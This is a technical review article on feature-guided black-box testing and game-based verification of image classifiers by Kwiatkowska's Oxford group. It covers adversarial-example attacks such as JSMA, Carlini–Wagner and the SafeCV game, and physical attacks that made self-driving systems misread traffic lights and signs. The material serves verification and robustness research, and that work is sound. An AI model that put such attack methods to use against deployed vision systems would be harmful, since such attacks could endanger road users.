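# Feature-guided testing and game-based verification of neural networks by Marta Kwiatkowska's group

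## The problem in 2017: small changes that fool image classifiers

Feature-guided testing and game-based verification are related methods for finding how much an image must change before a neural network misclassifies it. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford developed them between 2017 and 2020. Both treat the search for an error as a game in which one player picks a part of the image and the other alters pixels within it. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) used the game to find misclassified images and came with SafeCV, a software package that plays it. A second paper, published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2020 with the tool DeepGame, used the game to work out how far an image can change before an error becomes possible.

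The group came to neural networks from formal methods, which use mathematical models and proofs to check software and hardware against a specification. Matthew Wicker did the research for the first paper while visiting Oxford as an undergraduate from the University of Georgia. Xiaowei Huang had worked at Oxford on the group's earlier verification tool and had moved to the University of Liverpool by the time of the first game paper. Min Wu, Kwiatkowska's doctoral student, wrote part of DeepGame and ran its experiments. Wenjie Ruan joined for the second paper.

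### How a classifier decides, and how it fails

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from the range 0–255 to 0–1. The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit multiplies values from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A final step, the softmax, converts the last layer's scores into a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class, and these confidences add up to 1. The class with the highest confidence is the network's answer.

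Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a large set of examples, and the trained network can be very accurate. The digit-reading network that Wicker and colleagues tested has 600,810 parameters and correctly identifies more than 99% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection.

Even an accurate classifier can be fooled by an adversarial example, an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly but that it puts in a different class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such inputs in image classification. They also made Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural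 Networks with Provable Guarantees*, gives an example in which altering just one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign changed its classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

A faint change to every pixel can count as smaller or larger than a glaring change to one pixel, depending on how the change is measured. For example, suppose a grey image has four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Image A is a copy with the second value lowered by 0.3 and the fourth raised by 0.4. Image B is a copy with all four values raised by 0.1.

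| Measure | What it counts | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Image A is closer to the original by L0, but image B is closer by the other three measures. None of these measures matches human judgement of similarity very well, as Carlini and Wagner concede, but a computer can calculate them and nobody had agreed on anything better. L0 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner generally count changed pixels, while Wicker and colleagues count changed values, and one colour pixel holds three values.

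### Finding a failure and ruling one out

Suppose the network gives the original four-pixel image a confidence of 0.8 in the right class and 0.2 in the only other class, but misclassifies image A. Finding A shows that the nearest adversarial example lies at an L1 distance of 0.7 or less. This is an upper bound on the safe distance, since a closer adversarial example may exist. Verification seeks a lower bound, which is a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. The exact safe distance lies between these bounds, and the group later named it the maximum safe radius.

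Searching harder can only lower the upper bound. If a search finds nothing, the network may be safe or the search may be poor. For example, defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist attack, had cut the success rate of the known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote better attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. They also observed that lower bounds are much harder to get, and that every attempt until then had relied on approximations.

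One way to get a lower bound is to use the Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the network's confidence in a class can change as the input changes. If the cap is 0.5 per unit of L1 distance, moving the image by 0.4 changes any confidence by at most 0.2. Image B is therefore safe, even without running the network on it, because the confidence of 0.8 cannot fall below 0.6 and the rival class's 0.2 cannot rise above 0.4. The two confidences cannot meet before a distance of 0.6. *Mathematical theory of deep learning (2024)* gives the general rule of dividing the confidence margin (here 0.8 minus 0.2) by the fastest rate at which it can shrink (here 1, since both confidences may change by 0.5 per unit of distance). Together with image A, this puts the nearest adversarial example at a distance between 0.6 and 0.7.

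Wu notes that the usual layer types all have a Lipschitz constant, so the argument applies to practically every image classifier. How useful it is depends on how small a cap one can prove. With a cap of 50 instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives a safe distance of 0.006, which is correct but too small to be of much use.

### The tools available

Most attacks at the time were white-box, meaning they needed the network's architecture and weights. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how much each output would change if each input value changed slightly. It uses this table to score the input values by how strongly they push the image towards a chosen wrong class and away from the others. It then changes the values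 with the best score, recomputes the table and repeats until the class changes or it has altered too much of the image. On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen class 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the input values, or about 32 of the 784.

JSMA is greedy and never goes back on a choice. Carlini and Wagner instead set the task up as a single optimisation problem: find the change δ to the image x that minimises

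distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the network assigns the target class. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search never leaves the original image; if it is too large, the search rushes to any misclassified image and neglects the distance. They look for the smallest c that still succeeds and minimise by gradient descent, which means following the slope downhill in small steps. L0 has no slope to follow. For that measure they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixels that contribute least, and run it again on the rest, until they are left with a small set of pixels that suffices. On the undefended networks they tested, their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier methods in every case.

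An attacker without access to a network's weights could still fool it by attacking a substitute network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues sent images to a remote network and trained a substitute on the images and the labels it returned. They then attacked the substitute with white-box methods and tried the resulting images on the original. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The attack is black-box in that the attacker sees only the original network's outputs, but Wicker and colleagues had reservations. The method still follows the substitute's gradients, and only experiments supported the belief that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another.

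Unlike these methods, constraint solvers can show that an image is safe. They take a formula that combines the network with the negation of the desired property, and search for values that satisfy it. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution the property holds. ReLU units make this search hard. Each one is linear on either side of zero, so a solver could treat the two cases separately, but n units give 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

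In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid checking most of the cases. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It lets the input and output of a ReLU unit mismatch temporarily, repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only where necessary. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units, and proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. This was a large advance, but still well short of the thousands of neurons or more that *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks (2018)* said were needed. *Conv-Reluplex (2026)* builds on the approach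 for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

### The group's starting point: DLV

The Oxford group was interested in image classifiers from the start, and for those the gap was enormous. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu, all then in Oxford's computer science department, reported that an MNIST network had 630,016 ReLU nodes. They presented the work at the CAV conference in 2017 with a tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification). They aimed to search a neighbourhood of an image exhaustively, without encoding the whole network as a formula.

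Kwiatkowska's group starts with a region around the image and assumes that a human would give every point in it the same class. The region contains infinitely many points, so to make the search finite they choose a set of manipulations, each of which raises or lowers some of the values by a fixed step. They apply these one after another in all possible sequences until every path has left the region. If no point along the way changes class, the network is safe with respect to those manipulations.

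This does not yet cover the points between the steps. Huang and colleagues prove that it does if the manipulations are minimal, which means, roughly, that a class change inside a step always shows up at one of its ends. Their smallest experiment shows what can happen when the steps are too coarse. They trained a network to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, took the point (3.59, 1.11), and moved it by 1 in each direction. All eight neighbours kept the original class, so the point counted as safe with respect to the manipulations, even though the square around it contained points of the other class.

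DLV addresses this problem by also searching deeper layers of the network. It translates the region and the steps from one layer into the next, replaces each step with a chain of smaller ones, and searches again. In the curve example, the search in the first hidden layer found the class change that the search on the input had missed. If each layer properly refines the one before, safety in a deeper layer implies safety in the shallower ones. An image pixel takes only 256 levels, so one could in principle search in steps of a single level, which Huang and colleagues call exhaustive but impractical.

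All of this requires the network's code and trained weights. DLV reads the values inside the hidden layers and directly changes those furthest from the layer's average. When a change alters the predicted class, DLV has to find an input image that would produce the changed hidden values. For piecewise linear layers, it does this with Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Sometimes no such image exists, and DLV discards the point.

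Huang and colleagues claim that DLV is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists for the given region and family of manipulations. In practice, the regions were narrow. For MNIST, they varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, they varied up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. VGG16 classified one street sign as a "bird house" after 6,346 changes in that layer. DLV reported another sign safe at 20,000, but this result does not cover the remaining 99% of the layer. They also relaxed the refinement condition between layers, because computing it exactly led to steps so small that the search took too much computation. It seems fair to regard DLV on large networks as a systematic search whose proof applies to an idealised version of the method.

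DLV was respectable at finding adversarial examples. On 500 MNIST images, at settings where each method succeeded at least 97% of the time, JSMA made the smallest changes on average, followed by DLV and then the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel at once along the gradient. Only this ranking is safe to use, because the reported L1 averages are smaller than the L2 averages. The ordinary definitions rule that out, so the figures must be on some other scale. In this test, DLV followed one fixed order of changes. A variant explored many orders using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves through random play. On the single digit for which the comparison is shown, it found an adversarial example closer to the original image than JSMA did.

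Huang and colleagues say that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features, the groups of values that DLV manipulates together, and is prohibitive for larger images. They also had no practical way to tell whether a given step was minimal. The later game papers introduced the Lipschitz constant, which, as Wu explains, can guarantee that it is. Wicker and colleagues also objected that DLV and the white-box attacks depend on architecture and parameters that may change as a network keeps learning from new data. For guidance they used SIFT, an established algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image without a neural network.

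## The 2018 method: choosing pixels through image features

David Lowe introduced SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform) in 1999 to recognise objects in photographs. The algorithm blurs an image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next, which leaves patches that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. SIFT records a keypoint wherever a pixel in the result has a higher or lower value than all its neighbours, including those at slightly more and slightly less blur. It then halves the resolution and repeats the process to find larger patches. Each keypoint has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently it appears across blurs and resolutions.

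A photograph for VGG16 has about 50,000 pixels but far fewer keypoints, so using keypoints makes the search smaller. Wicker and colleagues also suspected that networks are fragile at the basic structural elements of an image, because they argue that these elements must play a part whenever any visual system mistakes an object. They add that SIFT and a trained network need not respond to the same features. The keypoints only set the initial probabilities of choosing pixels, and the search adjusts these based on how the network responds.

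### From keypoints to pixels

Keypoints alone may leave parts of the image uncovered. Wicker's group therefore surrounds each one with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the keypoint that never quite falls to zero. The keypoint's size sets the width. With a size of 2 pixels, a pixel 2 away from the centre is 61% as likely to be picked as the centre, and a pixel 6 away is about 1% as likely. Each keypoint i has a weight φᵢ, its response strength divided by the sum of all response strengths. If an image has only two keypoints, with strengths 0.06 and 0.02, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

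A Gaussian mixture combines these distributions into one by adding them up:

G(p) = φ₁G₁(p) + φ₂G₂(p) + … + φₖGₖ(p),

where p is a pixel. The preprint has a product sign where the sum should be, and Wicker and colleagues left it in the version published at the TACAS conference in 2018. It must be a slip. Multiplying Gaussians gives a single Gaussian, so all the keypoints would merge into one bump and the weights would drop out as a constant factor. The procedure they describe, picking a keypoint according to its weight and then a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian, is exactly how one samples from a weighted sum.

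### The game

The game starts from the original image. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II then picks pixels and chooses whether to raise or lower their values by the manipulation magnitude τ. Player I then takes another turn with the altered image. Play ends when the network misclassifies the image or when the image is further than a chosen distance d from the original.

In the experiments, Player II sets one pixel per move to an extreme value, 0 or 1. For a colour image, the move applies to all three of the pixel's colour values.

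The reward at the end of a play is one over the distance from the original, so an adversarial example with 4 changed values earns 0.25 and one with 10 earns 0.1. A play that leaves the region without an error also earns one over its distance, but this is always less than 1/d, and any adversarial example inside the region earns more. The only network output the reward uses is the class, so a move that cuts the network's confidence from 0.9 to 0.51 earns nothing extra if the class stays the same. The method therefore works on networks that return only labels, but it ignores the useful information in confidence scores.

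Player I always tries to maximise the reward, but Player II can have one of three roles:

- As a cooperator, Player II also maximises the reward, and the two together look for the nearest adversarial example.
- As an adversary, Player II picks the pixels that keep the reward low.
- As chance (Wicker's group calls this role "nature"), Player II draws pixels from the Gaussian mixture and picks plus or minus at random.

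The cooperator's distance and the adversary's distance form what they call a severity interval, and the distance for chance lies between them. This ordering is certain only under best play, so a search that stops early could return the three distances in the wrong order. All the reported experiments use the cooperator.

### Searching the game tree

Wicker's group estimates that the game has roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, states for small images such as those in MNIST, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for large photographs. This is too many to search exhaustively, so SafeCV uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the original image, the branches below it are the keypoints, and the branches below each keypoint are Player II's pixel changes. Every node stores the number of plays that passed through it and their total reward.

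Suppose a grey image has two keypoints, A and B, and the search has finished ten plays. Six went through A and earned 1.5 in total, an average of 0.25. Four went through B and earned 0.8, an average of 0.20. The next play begins with selection, which follows the branch with the highest upper confidence bound:

average reward + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where n is the number of plays through the parent node and nⱼ the number through the branch itself. The second term is large for branches that the search has neglected. For A the bound is 0.25 + 0.88 = 1.13, and for B it is 0.20 + 1.07 = 1.27. The search goes to B, even though A has done better so far.

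The expansion step then adds new moves below B, for example setting one nearby pixel to 1. In the simulation step, both players move at random from that position, using the original SIFT weights, until the play ends. Suppose the class changes once 4 values differ from the original, which gives a reward of 0.25. The last step, backpropagation, adds this reward and one visit to every node on the path. B now has an average reward of 0.21 over five plays. Its bound is 1.19, compared with 1.14 for A, so the search selects B again. If that play needs 10 changes and gives a reward of 0.1, B's bound falls to 1.10 while A's rises to 1.16, and the search returns to A.

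After a set time or number of rounds, the search commits to the move with the best average reward and continues with the resulting position as the new root. The user can stop it at any point and take the best adversarial example found so far.

The formula suits small images better than large ones. If an adversarial example takes 113 changes, the reward is below 0.01. After 20 plays, a keypoint visited ten times still has an exploration term of about 0.77, which is much larger than any difference in reward. Unless the software rescales the rewards, a 20-play search on a large photograph is close to trying the keypoints in turn.

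### What a full search would guarantee

By Theorem 2 of the paper, a complete search of the cooperative game's tree returns an adversarial example at least as close to the original as any other grid input in the target class. This holds because every grid input can be reached by some sequence of moves, so a complete search cannot miss one. The theorem does not cover images between the grid points. Wicker's group covers those with further theorems that use the Lipschitz constant, an approach the 2020 paper develops.

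The experimental shortcut of setting every changed pixel to 0 or 1 also limits what the theorem applies to, because the search covers only images whose changed pixels have those values. The shortcut suits L0, which ignores the size of a change, but a finer grid might contain an adversarial example with fewer changed pixels.

In practice the search stops when the best result has not improved for 1/ε rounds in a row, which is 10 or 20 rounds for the values of ε that Wicker's group mentions, 0.1 and 0.05. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it provides very little evidence of safety. There are about 250 billion ways to set four pixels of an MNIST image to black or white, and ten unsuccessful rounds examine next to none of them. The group writes that a network is safe when the algorithm cannot find adversarial examples, but this holds only for a completed search under the conditions of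 the further theorems. In practice, SafeCV gives an upper bound on the safe distance.

The bound can be exact when very few changes suffice. On two MNIST digits, a 2 misclassified as a 7 and a 6 misclassified as a 5, the search converged on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 rounds, and the group confirmed that these were optimal. Such a case can be checked directly by trying all 1,568 ways to set a single pixel to black or white. Other digits took four or six changes.

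### Results on standard datasets

Wicker and colleagues ran the game on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They allowed one minute per image and compared the average L0 distance with published figures for the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack and two variants of JSMA.

| Dataset | SafeCV | Carlini–Wagner | JSMA (two variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
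| MNIST | 14.1 values | 8.5 values | 17 and 20 values |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 values | 5.8 pixels | 25 and 20 values |

The search did better than JSMA without using gradients, which is impressive, but the comparison is loose. All the figures for the rival attacks come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, and the networks were probably not the same. The MNIST network in the main text has two convolutional layers, while the one the appendix attributes to Carlini and Wagner has four. The game was fast, whereas the group says that JSMA needs several minutes per image and the Carlini–Wagner attack ten times as long.

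The difference between pixels and values also matters on CIFAR-10. According to the paper's footnote, Carlini and Wagner's 5.8 pixels could mean anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values, a range that includes SafeCV's 9. If each SafeCV move changed all three values of a pixel, 9 values would be about three pixels, fewer than Carlini and Wagner's 5.8. Wicker's group concludes that the game could not beat Carlini and Wagner's attack. That seems right for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 figures are not enough to tell whether it holds there.

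It is also unclear how much SIFT contributed. According to the appendix, the tree search would learn which regions matter even from a random starting distribution, though more slowly. The appendix also suggests that any regular partition of the input could replace the keypoints for data other than images.

The VGG16 results are only individual examples. The network's label changed from great white shark to tiger shark after 113 pixel changes, from crutch to bakery after 143, from ice lolly to "nipple" after 241, and from pinwheel to radio telescope after 287. These are all well under 1% of the pixels. The plots level off within 20 simulations, which shows that the search had stopped improving, but not that these images need so many changes.

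### The traffic-light network

The most alarming results came from a much smaller network that classified traffic lights. The dashboard-camera company Nexar had published over 18,000 street images for a competition, labelled "red", "green" or "null" for no traffic light. Wicker's group tested the winning entry, which had an accuracy above 90%. Each image had 112 by 112 pixels with three values each, or 37,632 values in total. On 1,000 images, changing an average of 4.85 values, typically one or two pixels, was enough to change the network's classification. The search took 0.303 seconds per image.

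They then tried to make the network classify images as green. Of the 1,000 images, 500 were not already classified that way, and the search succeeded on all of them, changing 3.23 values and taking 0.21 seconds per image on average. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. The 500 presumably include street scenes with no traffic light, so not all of them were red lights. Still, a network whose answer so often depends on one pixel is hardly fit for use in a car, and the search took only minutes to show this. The group calls such examples somewhat artificial, because a real controller would also use other sensors.

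### Do adversarial examples survive a moving camera?

A driver's camera sees a sign from several positions. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this makes adversarial examples much less dangerous. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, a detector that locates and labels the objects in a scene, on the new photographs. With the strongest attack at 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack had almost no effect. This second comparison is weak, however, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance.

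They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO misread one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They tested the effect of angle in only one small experiment. The paper's title overstates its argument, which covers only "current constructions" and leaves open whether someone could build an example that works from most viewpoints. They wrote that adversarial examples might be a mere curiosity only if nobody could build one.

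Wicker and colleagues replied that their examples contradict these claims, because SIFT is unaffected by changes of scale and rotation. They photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford, generated adversarial examples against YOLO, printed one and photographed it from several angles and distances. In the pictures they show, YOLO labels one altered light as a pizza and the others as ovens, microwaves or television screens.

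The pictures show that an adversarial example can survive some camera movement, but SIFT's invariance does not explain why. That invariance means SIFT finds much the same keypoints when an image is enlarged or turned. Whether the network still makes the mistake depends on what it computes from the new pixels, and a camera further away may blend one white pixel into its neighbours. The game does not reward examples for surviving such changes. Without a success rate or a stated range of distances, the test is anecdotal, and Lu's group had already acknowledged that attacks can work from some positions.

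A much better answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They agreed that standard adversarial examples usually fail when the viewpoint changes, and built the changes into the optimisation. Their method looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

average of log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · average of distance(t(x′), t(x)),

where t is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of lighting or a new view of a three-dimensional object, and λ sets how much visible change to tolerate. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 called it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only 2. The method needs the network's gradients, and a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger change to the object.

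Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four researchers behind the original challenge, soon answered their own question for detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised a stop-sign pattern over frames from 12 videos. Three versions reliably fooled the detector when inserted digitally into video. When printed as signs, two worked only occasionally, and the third, which had the most extreme pattern, did better. A printed sign could therefore fool a detector in a moving car, but it no longer looked like a slightly altered stop sign.

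Papers from 2026 report attacks that work from a fair range of viewpoints. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and had high success rates against 12 sign-recognition models at up to 20 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes printed patches that hid their wearers from a detector, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of network. *AdvScene* (2026) still counts viewpoint, lighting and distance among the central difficulties for physical attacks, and calls their evaluation limited.

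Complete driving systems are harder to fool than single networks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although the attacks that did work could be completely reliable. One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments succeeds overall only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because one success is enough. *Experimental Evaluation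 of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a similar finding that attacks that cause a detector to miss its target more than 70% of the time can leave a full system's driving unchanged.

The later test most similar to the Oxford photographs used real traffic lights and a self-driving research car. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed printed patches of up to 80 by 80 centimetres under the lights, designed with full access to the detector. The patches barely lowered the system's confidence under a bright, clear sky, and attacking one light did not work at junctions with several relevant lights. In overcast weather, at a junction with a single light, the car could misclassify red as green at medium distance and drive on without slowing. Closer than 7 metres, the detected colour sometimes switched back and forth between red and green, and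 the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres it detected the red light every time, but was too close to stop before the line.

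## The 2020 method: a game that bounds the safe distance

SafeCV gives only an upper bound on the safe distance. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) wanted a lower bound as well. They kept the two players but changed the features, the scoring and the theorems. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2020.

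### Two safe distances

The maximum safe radius is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example:

MSR(α) = the smallest ‖α − α′‖ over all adversarial examples α′ with ‖α − α′‖ ≤ d,

where α is the original image, the double bars stand for the chosen distance measure, and d limits the region under study. If the region contains no adversarial example, Wu and colleagues set the radius to a value just above d.

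Their other quantity, feature robustness, depends on how the image is divided into features. In the 2018 paper, the features were SIFT keypoints with overlapping surroundings. In the 2020 paper, they are blocks, and every input value belongs to exactly one block. The blocks can come from SIFT, from clusters of similarly coloured pixels, or from a ranking of pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output. Wu became interested in features after noticing that some well-trained networks gave more weight to background pixels than to the object in the middle of the picture.

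A two-player game defines feature robustness. On each turn, the first player picks a feature and the second makes a change of any size within it. They continue until the network misclassifies the image. The first player tries to maximize the total length of the changes, and the second tries to minimize it.

Wu and colleagues also mention a simpler variant that finds the safe radius within each feature separately and takes the largest. Both versions give the same number, because the player making changes can go directly to the nearest adversarial example within the first feature, and by the triangle inequality, an indirect path is never shorter.

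Their worked example is a photograph with four features: sky, trees, a cat and grass. For simplicity, they measure distance by the number of changed pixels (L0). Changing two pixels is enough to fool the network, so the maximum safe radius is 2. If the changes must stay within a single feature, fooling the network takes 3 pixels in the sky, 4 in the trees, 3 in the cat and 5 in the grass. Feature robustness is the largest of these, 5.

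| Pixels one may change | Where an adversarial example exists |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | nowhere |
| 2 | only across two features |
| 3 | within the sky or within the cat |
| 4 | within the trees as well |
| 5 or more | within any feature |

With a budget of 4 pixels, adversarial examples exist, but restricting the changes to the grass rules them out. Wu and colleagues call this case controllable. With a budget of 7, adversarial examples exist whichever single feature the changes are restricted to. If the region under study extends only to 4 pixels, no change to the grass within it produces an adversarial example, so feature robustness is set to a placeholder value just above 4.

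Feature robustness is more useful for understanding a network than for judging its safety. It measures only the feature that is hardest to exploit, and an attacker would choose an easier one. An image whose four features took 1, 1, 1 and 50 changed pixels to exploit would score 50. The score also depends on how the image is divided into features. Splitting a feature in two can raise the score but never lower it, and if a single feature covers the whole image, the score equals the maximum safe radius.

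Wu suggests a more practical use that relies on the weakest feature instead. If a small ink stain on the weakest feature does not change the classification, the same stain on any other feature will not either. This holds as long as the stain stays within one feature. In the example, changing the classification takes 3 pixels within one of the weakest features, but only 2 pixels across a border between features.

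### The cooperative and competitive games

Wu notes that computing the maximum safe radius directly is NP-hard. The game therefore uses only grid inputs, in which every value differs from the original input's by a whole-number multiple of the step size τ. The rules are the same as in the 2018 game, except that Player II changes only one value per turn.

The score is now the final distance from the original, whereas the 2018 game used its reciprocal. Player II always tries to minimize the score. Player I does the same in the cooperative game but tries to maximize it in the competitive game. In the 2018 version, Player II's role varied instead, and one option was to move at random, which Wu and colleagues dropped.

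Theorem 3 restates the 2018 result for a complete search. The value of the cooperative game, meaning the score under best play, equals the distance to the nearest adversarial grid input. No play that ends in an error can score lower, because every such play ends at an adversarial grid input. Some play achieves this score by moving each value step by step towards its value in the nearest adversarial grid input. Every image on the way is closer to the original than the destination is, so it lies inside the region and cannot be adversarial. Play therefore continues until it reaches the destination. Because Player I may pick any feature on any turn, the choice of features does not affect the game's value, only how quickly a search finds a good play.

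Theorem 4 makes the corresponding claim for the competitive game, that its value equals feature robustness on the grid. This equality can fail because Player I can switch features after every step, which affects the moves open to Player II. Wu and colleagues argue that the order of the moves does not matter because the score depends only on the final image, but that holds only when the set of moves is fixed.

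Suppose an image has two values, each a separate feature, and the network's answer changes as soon as either value rises by 0.5. Feature robustness is then 0.5 in L1, because the side making changes can raise the chosen value by the full 0.5 at once. In the game with τ = 0.1, Player II raises a value by 0.1 per turn and needs five turns on the same value, but Player I can keep picking the value that has risen less. Both values then reach 0.4 before either reaches 0.5, so the final distance is 0.9.

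The error can only be an overestimate, because Player I can always stay with the hardest feature. Requiring Player I to choose once and keep to that choice fixes it. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues bound the safe radius of each feature separately and take the largest, so this problem should not affect their reported figures.

### From grid inputs to all images

The game says nothing yet about images between the grid inputs. The grid divides the space of images into cells with sides of length τ. The point of a cell furthest from all its corners is the centre, at a distance of

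h = ½ · (nτᵏ)^(1/k)

for n input values and the distance Lk. This comes to τ/2 for L∞, √n · τ/2 for L2 and nτ/2 for L1. Wu and colleagues conclude that every image in the region lies within h, or half a cell, of some grid input. Near the rim of the region the closest grid input may lie just outside, so a careful implementation would have to check those inputs too.

The next step uses the Lipschitz constants. Take a grid input g that the network puts in class A. Its confidence margin m(g) is the gap between the confidence in A and in the runner-up. Within a distance h of g, the confidence in A falls by at most h times A's Lipschitz constant, L(A). The confidence in a rival class B rises by at most h times L(B). The network's answer therefore stays the same throughout this distance if

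h · (L(A) + L(B)) ≤ m(g)

for every rival class B.

Theorem 1 assumes that this condition holds at every grid input in the region. Let r be the maximum safe radius, so that the nearest adversarial example lies at distance r. Some grid input lies within h of that example. Since the network's answer does not change over this distance, the network misclassifies the grid input as well. The nearest adversarial grid input is therefore at most r + h from the original. It is also at least r away, because it is itself an adversarial example. If the cooperative game returns the distance F, then

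F − h ≤ r ≤ F.

How useful this is depends heavily on the distance measure. An MNIST image has 784 values, so with τ = 0.1 half a cell measures 0.05 in L∞, 1.4 in L2 and 39.2 in L1. Reducing the L2 error to 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.007, just under two of the 255 grey levels.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not extend to L0. An image between the grid inputs differs from each of them in at least one value, so its L0 distance to the grid is at least 1 however small the steps are. The cat example therefore illustrates the definitions but not the guarantee.

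### What changed from the 2018 version

Wicker and colleagues had given a similar theorem in 2018. They assumed that if the network classifies a grid input correctly, it also correctly classifies every input within an L1 distance of τ/2. From this they concluded that if the game finds no adversarial grid input, the region contains no adversarial examples.

For images with more than one value, this does not follow. The centre of a square cell is at an L1 distance of τ from each corner, twice the distance the assumption covers. The zones around the four corners cover only half the square. With n values they cover 1/n! of a cell, which is a sixth for three values and about one part in 3.6 million for ten. An adversarial example could lie in the uncovered part. Wicker and colleagues use L1 zones in their theorem but say that other distance measures would work provided the zones cover the whole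 region, which L∞ zones of the same radius do.

Their rule for choosing τ has a separate problem. It requires τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the "minimum confidence gap for a class change". This gap is the smallest difference, over all pairs of inputs in different classes, in the network's confidence in the first input's class. Two inputs just either side of a class boundary have almost the same confidences, say 0.501 and 0.499, and there are always pairs closer still. ℓ is therefore zero, and no positive τ satisfies the rule. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, which would give a positive number, but the proof would no longer apply.

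The later theorem corrects the size of the zones and replaces the single global gap with a margin at each grid input. This is an improvement because a program can calculate these margins as it builds the grid. But margins shrink near a class boundary, and Theorem 1 requires a large enough margin at every grid input in the region, including those next to the boundary.

### Can the margin condition hold?

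A network with a single input value is simple enough to check by hand. The calculation below follows from the definitions and does not appear to have been published as a criticism of the theorem.

Let the network's confidences be 1 − x in class A and x in class B, for x between 0 and 1. Both Lipschitz constants are 1. The class boundary is at 0.5 and the original input is at 0.2, so the maximum safe radius is 0.3. Half a cell is τ/2, and the condition reduces to τ being at most the margin.

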